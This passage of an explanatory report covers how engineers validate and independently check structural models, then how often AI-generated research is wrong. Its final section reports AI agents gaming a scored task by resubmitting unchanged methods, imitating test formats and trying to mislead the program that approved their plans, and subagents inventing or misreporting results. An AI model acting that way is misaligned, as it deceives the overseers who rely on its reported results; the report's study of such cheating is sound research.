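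Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, call such contests "in essence, a lottery", because entrants don't get the material properties they need. They studied a similar contest at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, which had 59 entrants and a winner who was only 2.7% too high. They estimated that an entrant with so little information had about a 0.9% chance of getting that close. On that estimate, the chance that at least one of 59 independent entrants would do so is

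1 − 0.991⁵⁹ = about 41%.

The winner's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the method is good. Xu and colleagues also have a stake in the argument, because one of them developed the kind of fracture analysis they defend. They write that the winners at both Berkeley and Toronto used simpler beam calculations, which conflicts with the Toronto winners' description of their method.

But most of the spread at Toronto must have come from the entrants' methods and assumptions, not the missing data. Xu and colleagues tried three realistic sets of properties for the Berkeley concrete, all with the same compressive strength, and calculated failure loads of 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons. The highest is 1.7 times the lowest, whereas the Toronto entries differed by a factor of 15. Practising engineers also have to design thick slabs before anyone has mixed the concrete, so the contest was a fair test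 of what they can do with the information they normally have.

Thick concrete without stirrups is an unusually hard problem, and experts would probably agree much more closely on the forces in an ordinary steel frame. But predictions went badly in another contest besides Toronto's. *Predicting the responses of reinforced concrete slab strips subjected to axial tension* describes an international contest in which even experienced entrants still found cracked strips a significant challenge. The safest response to the Toronto result may be for designers to add stirrups so that they don't need the prediction. Collins and colleagues found that even the minimum amount suppresses the size effect.

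### Saying what the model is for

A model that works for one structure may fail for another, so engineers also need to state its limits. In a brochure about its modelling standards, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME (2026)) summarises a useful rule from its standard for medical devices. The evidence for a model should depend on how heavily a decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision would do. By this rule, a rough model is good enough for comparing two roof layouts, but a model used to design a joint that holds up a whole bridge needs much more evidence.

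The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Modelling process* separates the "solution", the raw output, from the "accepted output", the part that someone has assessed and approved for use. If the designers at FIU had recorded such an assessment, they would have had to explain why they accepted the lower of their two results.

The European code for steel structures added a part on finite element analysis, EN 1993-1-14, in 2025. Dunai and colleagues call it the first standardised framework for designing steel structures with this method. It covers the usual approach, in which a program calculates the forces and the engineer calculates the strength with formulas, as the Hartford designers did. It also covers analyses in which the program calculates the load at which the structure fails. For these, the engineer may have to apply a further safety factor for uncertainty in the model.

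Under the code, engineers should validate a model separately for each kind of behaviour they want to predict, so a good match for yielding doesn't justify using the model for buckling. For routine work, they can validate a model once and rely on that validation for similar models. But somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and the Sleipner team misjudged this with its skewed elements.

The code also has a check for surprising results. If a finite element model's result differs from a traditional calculation by more than 15 to 20%, the engineer has to prove that the model is appropriate. For example, a traditional calculation might find that a beam is using 95% of its strength, while the model finds only 70%, which is about a quarter lower. Once the engineer has proved that the model is appropriate, its result can stand even if the difference is large.

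A rule like this would also have required an explanation at FIU, but EN 1993-1-14 applies only to steel, and the bridge was concrete. Even for steel, its limits on how far the metal may stretch don't yet cover connections, where many failures begin. Another group is still working on limits for connections.

### Law, standards and advice

The law requires much less of engineers than these documents recommend. The Florida rule makes engineers responsible for the results of their software, and the state can discipline an engineer who breaks it. This gives them a strong reason to check their results, but the rule doesn't require them to run a benchmark or refine a mesh, so they have to decide how to check.

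A standard is compulsory only if a law, a contract or an approving authority requires it. In Britain, BSI's *Eurocode 3* (2025) lists EN 1993-1-14 as a document engineers can use to prepare for the next generation of codes, but the previous generation still applies. An engineer there could therefore comply without following the new rules yet.

ASME's V&V 10, the general standard for checking models of solids and structures, is even less prescriptive. The 2019 edition, *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics*, is meant to provide "a common language, a conceptual framework, and general guidance". V&V 10 began in 2006 as a guide, and *Overview of the Guide for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* explains that many readers had wrongly expected a step-by-step procedure. The committee thought such a procedure was many years away.

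ASME explains that the guide also allows for less checking when budgets are smaller and risks are lower. Lower risk is a good reason to check less, but a smaller budget isn't, because it doesn't change how much checking the structure needs.

Advice from the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a professional body based in London, is voluntary, but a court might consider it when deciding whether an engineer had taken reasonable care. ENR's *Book Stresses Stopping to Think* (2002) reported on its earlier guidelines for using computers. IStructE still gives much the same reason for its guidance, which is that designers had time to rethink their assumptions when calculation was slow, and now they have to set that time aside.

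IStructE's *Calculation models* (2026), a new guide announced in July 2026, covers quality control for software-based calculations. It comes with a *Calculation model design and check certificate*, on which the designer confirms having checked the work, a technical manager reviews it, and a checker confirms that the data are accurate, the methods suitable and the results consistent with expectations. Comparing the results with expectations could have helped at Sleipner, but only if the checker had formed an expectation before looking at the computer's answer. People can sign a form like this without doing the work, as happened with the certificates for the FIU bridge.

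### Guidance on AI tools

Professional bodies have started to apply the same ideas to AI. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* gives examples of how engineers might use AI, such as to help create finite element models, design parts of a structure and write reports. IStructE's document on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is a companion to the guide on calculations, so IStructE treats their output as another kind of calculation to control.

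Advice on responsibility is much the same everywhere. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) tells engineers that they remain responsible for the final decision and that work done with AI must meet the same safety standards as any other work. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* describes AI as an assistant that can do repetitive calculations and look for load combinations the engineer has missed, but cannot make engineering judgements. This advice goes little further than the rule Florida adopted for ordinary software in 1993.

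English law seems to reach a similar result without a special rule. The law firm HCR Law warns in *AI and professional negligence* that professionals who pass on wrong AI output may face a claim, because they remain responsible for the work that reaches the client.

Professional bodies differ in how firmly they regulate the use of AI. A standard from RICS, the surveyors' body, requires members to tell clients when and how they use AI, according to an article in Building. The law firm Beale & Co compared the professional bodies and found that the architects' guidance was only advisory and that the Institution of Civil Engineers had no formal standard on AI.

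Not all of the usual checks carry over to language models. A conventional program normally gives the same answer for the same input, so a benchmark result is evidence of how it will perform on the next run, but a language model may give different answers to the same question. The LE1 target may also have been in the model's training data, since several companies publish it, so a correct answer of 92.7 would be very weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

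Engineers can check more when the AI tool only prepares a model for a conventional program to solve. They can refine the mesh, add up the reactions and compare the result with a hand estimate, as they would for a colleague's model. But they did not choose the supports or decide which parts to leave out, so they have to identify the model's assumptions before they can judge whether they are reasonable.

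## Who must check a structural design, and how much does checking catch?

An engineer can refine a mesh or run a benchmark alone, but may well miss a forgotten load or brace again when rereading the work. Many governments therefore require a second engineer to check certain designs before construction starts. Their rules differ on which designs need a check, who hires the checker and how much of the analysis the checker has to repeat. Some of the most detailed rules cover British highway bridges and date from a series of collapses around 1970.

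### The box-girder bridges

A steel box girder is a long hollow beam built from thin plates. It is light for its strength, but thin plates buckle easily, and construction can load them in ways the finished bridge never will. In 1970 the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed during construction, killing four people. A few months later the West Gate Bridge over the Yarra in Melbourne collapsed and killed 35, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers.

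At Milford Haven the weak parts seem to have been the diaphragms, the plates that stand across the inside of the box to stiffen it. According to the *Milford Haven Bridge* page in Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, a later simulation by aircraft engineers suggested that the load on the diaphragms could have been twice the load at which they would buckle.

Hansard (1970), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the government announced a technical committee that November, three weeks after the Melbourne collapse. Its task was to consider whether other large box-girder bridges needed to be designed or erected differently. It became known as the Merrison Committee, after its chairman, the physicist Alec Merrison. While the committee was working, another box-girder bridge, over the Rhine near Koblenz, collapsed and killed 12 people.

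The committee soon recommended interim rules for checking existing designs, and the government restricted traffic on trunk road bridges until engineers had checked them against those rules. According to a question in Hansard (1971), 42 bridges were partly closed and another 61 were delayed during construction. The minister, Peter Walker, described the risk as slight.

By March 1972, engineers had finished checking 35 of the restricted bridges. According to Hansard (1972), 20 complied with the new rules and 15 (43%) needed strengthening. These figures are valuable because they cover a whole group of bridges, most of which had shown no sign of trouble, whereas most evidence about design errors comes from structures that failed. Some of the 15 designs may have contained no mistakes, however, because the rules were new and a designer could have followed the older ones correctly and still produced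 a bridge that failed the check.

The final report came in 1973, with an appendix of rules for design and workmanship (Hansard, 1973). The government also changed how it approved bridges. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (CG 300, 2025) lists three changes. The ministry would examine a designer's criteria and methods but not the calculations. It would require a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and the calculations. For all but minor structures, it would have to agree the type of bridge, the materials and the method of analysis in advance.

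### Britain's four categories

CG 300 still works this way. A newer version has replaced the 2025 one, which sorted structures into four categories.

| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 metres, retaining walls under 2.5 metres | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 1 | Single spans of 5 to 20 metres, retaining walls of 2.5 to 7 metres | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
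| 2 | Anything that does not fit another category | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 metres, novel designs, movable bridges, post-tensioned concrete | A team from a separate organisation |

The designer proposes a category and the highway authority accepts or changes it, taking account of how complex the design is and what would happen if the structure failed. A simple structure that departs from the published standards usually moves up to category 2. The FIU bridge would have been in category 3 for at least three reasons: it spanned 53 metres, used post-tensioned concrete and had no known precedent.

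Before detailed design begins, the designer writes a document called an approval in principle, which sets out the loads, the standards and the method of analysis. The checker must agree to it before the authority does. The authority does not review calculations, even if the designer sends them.

The checker then builds a separate model. The two teams must not exchange calculation sheets, but they may talk to make sure their results are comparable. If they can't resolve a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. Finally, each team signs a certificate, and construction can't start until the authority has accepted both.

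For category 3, the designer proposes the checking firm and the authority considers whether it has enough experience. CG 300 is meant for many kinds of contract, so who pays the checker can vary by project. The designer and the checker each remain responsible for their own work, including the programs they use, even after the authority gives its approval. Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* notes that most British highway authorities use the process, though each may have its own guidance on when to apply it.

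### Germany and the Eurocode

In Germany, each state recognises the individual engineers who may check structural designs. These checking engineers, called *Prüfingenieure*, need long experience and must show that they are independent of the projects they check. The model building code, on which the states base their own laws, requires a check of the structural calculations for taller buildings. It also requires one for smaller buildings and for structures such as bridges and grandstands if they meet a list of criteria for difficulty.

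The building authority usually appoints the checking engineer. The owner pays, but an official scale sets the fee according to the value and difficulty of the structure, so checkers can't compete by offering to do less for less money. They normally do their own calculations to compare with the designer's, and they inspect the work on site. Because they act for the authority, the state rather than the engineer is usually liable to people harmed by a negligent check. In some states the owner hires a recognised expert directly, and that expert is personally liable.

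The Eurocode's basic standard, EN 1990, describes three levels of checking in an annex. The designers check their own work at the lowest level, other people in the same organisation check it at the middle level, and a different organisation checks it at the highest. The level depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A barn would normally need only the lowest level and a concert hall the highest, so an arena like Hartford's would need an outside check. The annex is advisory, though, and leaves each country to decide who appoints and pays the checker, whether the checker needs a separate model, and who is liable.

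### American rules

The United States has no national rule for checking buildings, and most states don't require an outside review of the structure. Connecticut law requires a review by an independent structural engineer if a building reaches any one of several thresholds, which include four storeys, a clear span of 150 feet and room for 1,000 people. The local building official has to require the review, and the owner pays for it. The Hartford arena would have qualified by both its span and its capacity.

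When the FIU bridge was designed, Florida required an outside review of any bridge that was a new type, used new materials or construction methods, or had unusual connections, according to the NTSB. Under FIU's request for proposals, the design-build team had to pay for the review. The contractor, MCM, agreed in February 2017 to cover the fee.

| | British highways (category 3) | Germany | Florida bridges in 2016 | Large Connecticut buildings |
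|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who arranges the check | Designer proposes a firm, authority agrees | Usually the building authority | Design-build team hires a state-approved firm | Local building official requires it |
| Who pays | Depends on the contract | Owner, on an official scale | Design-build team | Owner |
| Separate analysis | Yes | Usually comparative calculations | Yes, with a different program | Left to the reviewer |
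| Who is liable | Designer and checker, each for their own work | Designer, and usually the state for the check | Engineer of record for the design, reviewer for its certificate | Engineer of record for the design |

As written, Florida's rule was at least as strict as Britain's, since it required a different program as well as a separate model. The German system differs most in how it handles money. FIGG asked for a cheaper check, which a German designer can't do.

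### What changed after the FIU collapse

In 2019 the NTSB made 11 recommendations. It asked Florida to require reviewers of unusual bridges to check the forces at every joint and to prove they were qualified before signing a certificate. It also asked the state to add guidance on redundancy, to have its own staff monitor unusual bridges that local bodies were building, and to require builders to close the road and support the bridge as soon as structural cracks appeared.

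The NTSB asked the Federal Highway Administration and the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes the national bridge code, to work together on the formula that FIGG had misused and develop a requirement for reasonable estimates of the shear, friction and clamping force at such a joint. It also asked AASHTO to add guidance on redundancy to two of its publications. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB asked FIGG to train its staff to use the formula and to obtain proof of a reviewer's qualifications before signing a contract.

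Florida had already changed its law. Since July 2019 the state's transport department has had to review the plans of any transport project on, over or under its land, whoever is paying for it. In October 2019 the department was also considering new wording for its manual to make clear that it could reject designs that did not meet its standards.

The new law might not have prevented the FIU bridge collapse, because the department reviewed those plans even without the law and made no calculations. The law requires the department to check that plans comply with its standards, but doesn't explicitly require it to recalculate the forces. The recommendation about joints addresses what went wrong more directly.

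On the day the NTSB adopted its report, Florida's transport secretary, Kevin Thibault, said in a statement printed in Equipment World's *NTSB* that the department had already made many of the improvements and that he would ensure it followed all the recommendations. It is uncertain which of the 11 recommendations are still open in 2026. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, its summary page, lists the organisations that received recommendations but not what they did about them.

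### How many errors do checkers find?

Researchers can't easily measure how much checking catches on real projects, because nobody knows how many errors a design contained to begin with, so some have planted errors instead. For *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking*, practising structural engineers received wind load calculations for a low building, with several mistakes added. The researchers compared the mistakes the engineers found with the size of each mistake, its effect on the design and the time spent checking, according to the abstract.

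The effect of a mistake can be quite different in size from the mistake itself. Wind pressure rises with the square of the wind speed, so a designer who uses 32 metres per second instead of 40 gets the speed wrong by 20% but calculates a pressure that is 36% too low. A checker looking for odd numbers may accept the 32 because it is an ordinary wind speed, but one who works out the pressure from the code would find the mistake.

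Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, compared three kinds of check: self-checking, independent checking of the detailed calculations, and overview checking of the design as a whole. They studied self-checking by having engineering students reassess their own examination answers, and the other two by surveying practising engineers.

The wind-load survey concluded that existing mathematical models of checking were too simple, while Stewart and Melchers thought fairly simple ones could describe parts of the process. These conclusions are compatible if each kind of check follows its own pattern. But the abstract of *Checking models in structural design* calls the data limited and the results preliminary, so neither study supports a single detection rate that an engineer could apply to a real project.

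The experiments also differ from real checking. Students have little experience, and an examination answer is much shorter than the calculations for a building. Engineers who receive calculations from a researcher probably suspect mistakes, which may make them more alert than when checking a respected colleague's work. But they may also try less hard, because nobody will be hurt if they miss something.

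Another study, *Error control in member design*, simulated an engineer making errors at various steps while designing a sloping roof beam for a steel-framed building, and one or more people then checking the work. Checks were most effective when they caught between 60% and 90% of errors, and two separate checks were often enough to almost eliminate failures caused by human error.

Suppose a design has 100 errors and each checker finds 60% of those that remain. The first checker leaves 40, the second leaves 16 and the third leaves about 6. If each finds 90%, two checkers leave one. Both calculations assume that later checkers find the same share of errors as the first. In practice, errors that survive one check are probably harder to find, especially if the checkers think alike. The simulation is also more useful for routine work than for unusual structures, because a roof beam is a standard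 task with well-known rules.

*Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (STRUCTURE magazine, 2014) draws on engineers' descriptions of mistakes they had come across in their careers. Of 87 problems, 14 were discovered only in the field. In 39 instances, the engineer had found a mistake in someone else's work or someone else had found one in theirs. The article reasonably treats this as evidence for having a second person check the work.

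The 87 errors include only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed, so they don't show that engineers catch 84% of all errors before construction. A beam with half its intended strength may stand for decades under light loads, and nobody would mention it in an interview. Most of the engineers were experienced and spent more time reviewing than designing, and the article suggests they may have preferred not to discuss their own mistakes.

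The way people use a model may also affect what they notice. In *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, Savoie and Frey planted a mistake in a model that engineers were using for a design task. They gave the engineers different plans for trying out alternatives, to test whether the plan affected their chances of finding the mistake. There is good reason to expect an effect, because the result of changing five things at once is much harder to predict than the result of changing one. An engineer who only thickens a beam, for example, should see it sag less, and would be suspicious if the model showed it sagging more.

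### What weakens a check

Most conditions that weaken a check exist before the checker starts work. A checker who accepts the designer's assumptions can repeat every calculation and still miss the main error. For example, if both teams model a beam's pinned ends as fixed, they will get the same wrong bending moment even if they build separate models in different programs.

Britain's approval in principle could help because it makes the designer state the main assumptions early, when the checker and the authority can question them. But it could also hurt, because once they have all agreed, the checker has to work in accordance with that document. CG 300 still instructs the checker to report anything in it that needs changing, so a good checker will keep questioning it after signing.

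Using different software for the check is less important than it sounds, because it protects against a fault in one program, and the failures examined so far came mainly from the model or the strength calculation.

A narrow scope can do more harm, as the reviews at Sleipner and FIU showed. A designer who chooses what to show a checker tends to choose the parts that seem risky, and the mistakes may be elsewhere. CG 300 instead requires the checker to examine all aspects of the design and confirm that the drawings match the calculations.

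A low fee usually means less time. Suppose a checker finds the same share of the remaining errors each week and would find 90% in ten weeks. In seven weeks the same checker would find about 80%, so cutting the time by 30% would double the number missed. Real checking won't be this regular, but the last weeks may matter more than their share of the cost. A checker who is short of time will probably also drop the work that takes longest, such as analysing joints one by one.

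A checker's advice is harder to follow when the checker is appointed late. By April 2016 Florida's transport department had closed its comments on the preliminary plans for the FIU bridge, but FIGG didn't ask for bids from reviewers until after a meeting at the end of June. When FIGG answered several of the department's technical concerns that summer, it added that it would make no changes that altered its foundation plans. The department had the power to insist, but a reviewer whom FIGG was paying would have found it harder to demand a different layout at that stage.

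The dates also suggest haste. The reviewer certified the foundation plans on 13 September, three days before the date on its contract. The two firms had agreed the fee and scope by email a month earlier, so the work may have been authorised, but little time was left for major changes.

Even a correct check can go out of date. Under CG 300, if a design deviates from its approval in principle, the approval is invalid until the authority agrees a revision. If the builder's erection method would stress the finished bridge differently from what the designer intended, the authority must accept the change before erection begins. An approval also lapses after three years if construction has not started. Rules like these would have made it harder to treat the missing splays at Nicoll Highway, or the tightening of the rods at FIU, as minor site decisions, if someone had recognised them as design changes.

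### The case against more checking

Adding checkers may make each of them less careful. Thirty-seven people from the university, the state, the county, the federal government and their consultants reviewed the FIU plans. The state's transport department described its review as high-level and pointed out that the bridge also required an independent check. Each group could reasonably believe that somebody else was doing the detailed calculations, but nobody outside FIGG did them for the joint.

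This is a good argument against having many people look briefly at the same drawings, but a weaker one against a single thorough check. After the box-girder collapses, Britain's ministry made one checker certify the calculations rather than getting involved in them itself. Under CG 300, a single organisation takes responsibility for the whole design and another for the whole category 3 check, and two named people sign for each. Signatures make it clear who was supposed to do the work, but they don't guarantee that it was done well, as the certificates for the FIU bridge showed.

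Cost is a stronger objection. Suppose a full check costs $100,000 and would catch 60% of the errors that could bring a bridge down, and suppose a collapse would cost $20 million. The check pays for itself only if

chance of such an error × 0.6 × $20 million

is more than $100,000, which means at least one design in 120 must contain one. That is far too pessimistic for an ordinary short bridge, so society would spend more on checking than it saved. For a concrete truss unlike any other bridge, over a busy road, one in 120 doesn't seem far-fetched. If the deaths and disruption raised the cost of a collapse to $200 million, one in 1,200 would be enough. The calculation also leaves out the smaller mistakes that a checker finds, some of which would be expensive to correct on site.

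This supports categories like those in CG 300, with outside checks only for structures that are complex or would do great harm if they failed. But the designer proposes the category, and may choose one that is too low if they don't realise the structure is unusual. The authority's power to raise the category is therefore important, but the authority needs engineers who can recognise an unusual design.

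Checking also takes time. In 1971 the government delayed dozens of bridges over a risk it called slight. By the following March, engineers had found that more than half of the restricted bridges they had checked needed no work. Drivers had faced unnecessary restrictions on those bridges, but nobody could have known that without checking.

CG 300 reduces the delay by letting the design and the check happen at the same time, so the checker can raise problems while the designer is still working. Florida's transport department saved time on the FIU bridge in a riskier way, by accepting nearly complete plans without the reviewer's comments, which would have been most useful at that stage.

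## How often is AI-generated research wrong, and who finds the errors?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, which don't measure how much of the work was right.

The main tests published in 2026 don't give a general error rate either. In one, experts rejected both papers written by AI agents. In another, a monitoring system caught agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts a day after publishing them. These figures count different things, so they can't be combined or compared.

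### Two papers on unpublished questions

An AI agent is a model that can run programs, search the web and work through a long task with little help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle.

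The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for running experiments. The original authors then graded the results on a conference scale of 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) and the other paper a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce every result. They went wrong in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions. The agent working on the detector dropped each of its six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed methods don't show that every method would fail. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Rerunning the code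 would not have revealed these errors, because the agents concluded too much from small, hand-picked or artificial data.

AI reviewers noticed many of these faults before the human experts did. Each agent could send drafts to a second AI agent that saw only the paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It objected to the hand-picked traits in the personas paper, as the human expert later did. But it listed such problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

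It isn't clear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported results. The main agent had been told to double-check this work, and it caught all five before they reached the final papers.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a rejected paper isn't necessarily false. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers who designed the test acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. They plan further tests with more papers and newer models.

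### Tuning results to the score

Agents do much better when a program can score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five standard tests.

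For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluators multiplied these shares together across the tests and took the root, so a method that scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0 got zero overall. This stopped agents from doing well by improving on one test and ignoring another.

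The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours. The top methods also beat the untrained model on extra tests, one per behaviour, that the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, at least for behaviours that such tests can measure. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes the model behind the agents.

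The comparison with people is weaker. The best agent methods outscored the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had offered ideas for. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would usually be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

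Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. The monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had made training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored well by luck, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

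These 39 cases, or 2.4%, include only the cheating that the monitor detected, not cheating that the monitor missed or honest mistakes. The monitor that confirmed them was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no fixed score to raise.

Much research can't be scored by a program, and errors there may be harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about research on making AI systems behave as intended, because some of that work depends on judgements that are hard to supervise. Even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research, the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. The argument isn't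 based on measurement, and a count of detected errors could neither confirm nor refute it.

### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be easier to check, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that results no computer had checked might have problems, and promised to keep earlier versions public when it made corrections.

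OpenAI made the first corrections the day after it released the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

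Mint credits OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that errors had invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected papers.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, coincidentally the same percentage as the cheating cases. This figure includes only manuscripts in which somebody had found a fault, so the true share is probably higher, though some of the faults were minor. The error rate for the whole collection is unknown because most of it still needs expert checking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals,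 which is mildly reassuring but could also mean that few people had read the papers closely.

A reader would also need to know about the model's failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland has asked the company to also release the problems the model failed to solve.

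The number of failures affects how much readers should trust the successes. Suppose a model produces 400 correct proofs and 3,600 convincing but wrong ones, and a check lets through all the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The published set then contains 72 wrong proofs out of 472, or 15%. If the model had produced only 400 wrong proofs, the same check would let through 8, or about 2% of the published set. The real model may have produced no proof for most of the problems it couldn't solve, which would leave few wrong proofs to filter out.

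An earlier test avoided this difficulty by fixing the number of problems in advance. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems, called First Proof, whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI shared its attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It first thought that six were right, then reduced this to at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Up to half the attempts therefore failed, including one that OpenAI had thought was right. Ten problems are too few for a precise error rate, and the October manuscripts came from a later model.

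### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

OpenAI has translated about 42% of the main October results into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and earlier results. If it accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is proved unless Lean itself has a fault, which is very unlikely. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error like the one in the withdrawn papers.

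Lean lets a writer put "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a proof can be incomplete. Quartz (2026) reported that the files for ten earlier results, which OpenAI published in August, contained no "sorry". A reader also has to check that the writer has not added the difficult part as an extra axiom.

The reader's larger task is to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) is 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid under Lean's definition of subtraction, but anyone reading the statement as ordinary arithmetic would expect −1.

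Conditions that contradict each other cause a similar problem. Lean will accept a proof that every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because no such numbers exist. In a real theorem, the contradiction may be hidden in several pages of definitions. Checking the proof again won't reveal it, just as solving a structural model's equations again won't reveal a missing brace. Someone has to read the definitions and try them on simple examples.

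The written paper must be compared separately with the Lean proof, as OpenAI's work showed on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

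If Hansen is right, the result stands, but Lean does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method could be studying a proof with a mistake in it.

Even a correct statement may not answer the question people care about. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on sound foundations. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month while examining it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the blog of Columbia University's Peter Woit, describes the committee's review of the central part as mainly a check that the Lean code agreed with the claims in words. That check is necessary, and Lean can't do it itself.

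OpenAI described one part of the work as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit says that part has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. He also denies that the central result solves half of the Yang–Mills prize problem. Woit is a hostile critic who calls the announcement a publicity stunt, but other physicists can easily check whether the Higgs field is missing. If it is, OpenAI's description is inaccurate even if the Lean proof is flawless.

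Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, had come up with some of the October questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. A model that generates its own questions could produce many correct theorems that nobody needs.

Mistakes in citations also escape the check. Language models sometimes invent references, which a reader can discover by looking them up, but it takes longer to notice that a real paper doesn't prove what the manuscript claims. The October revisions corrected citations, though it is unclear whether any of these had been to papers that don't exist. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the October papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

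### Who has time to read it?

If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of these results had no Lean proof in October. At a week per result, one expert would need more than four years to check them. OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many experts could share the work, but only a few people may know enough to judge a particular result.

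Experts may also not want to check the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When an expert gives up on a paper, it remains unclear whether the paper is correct.

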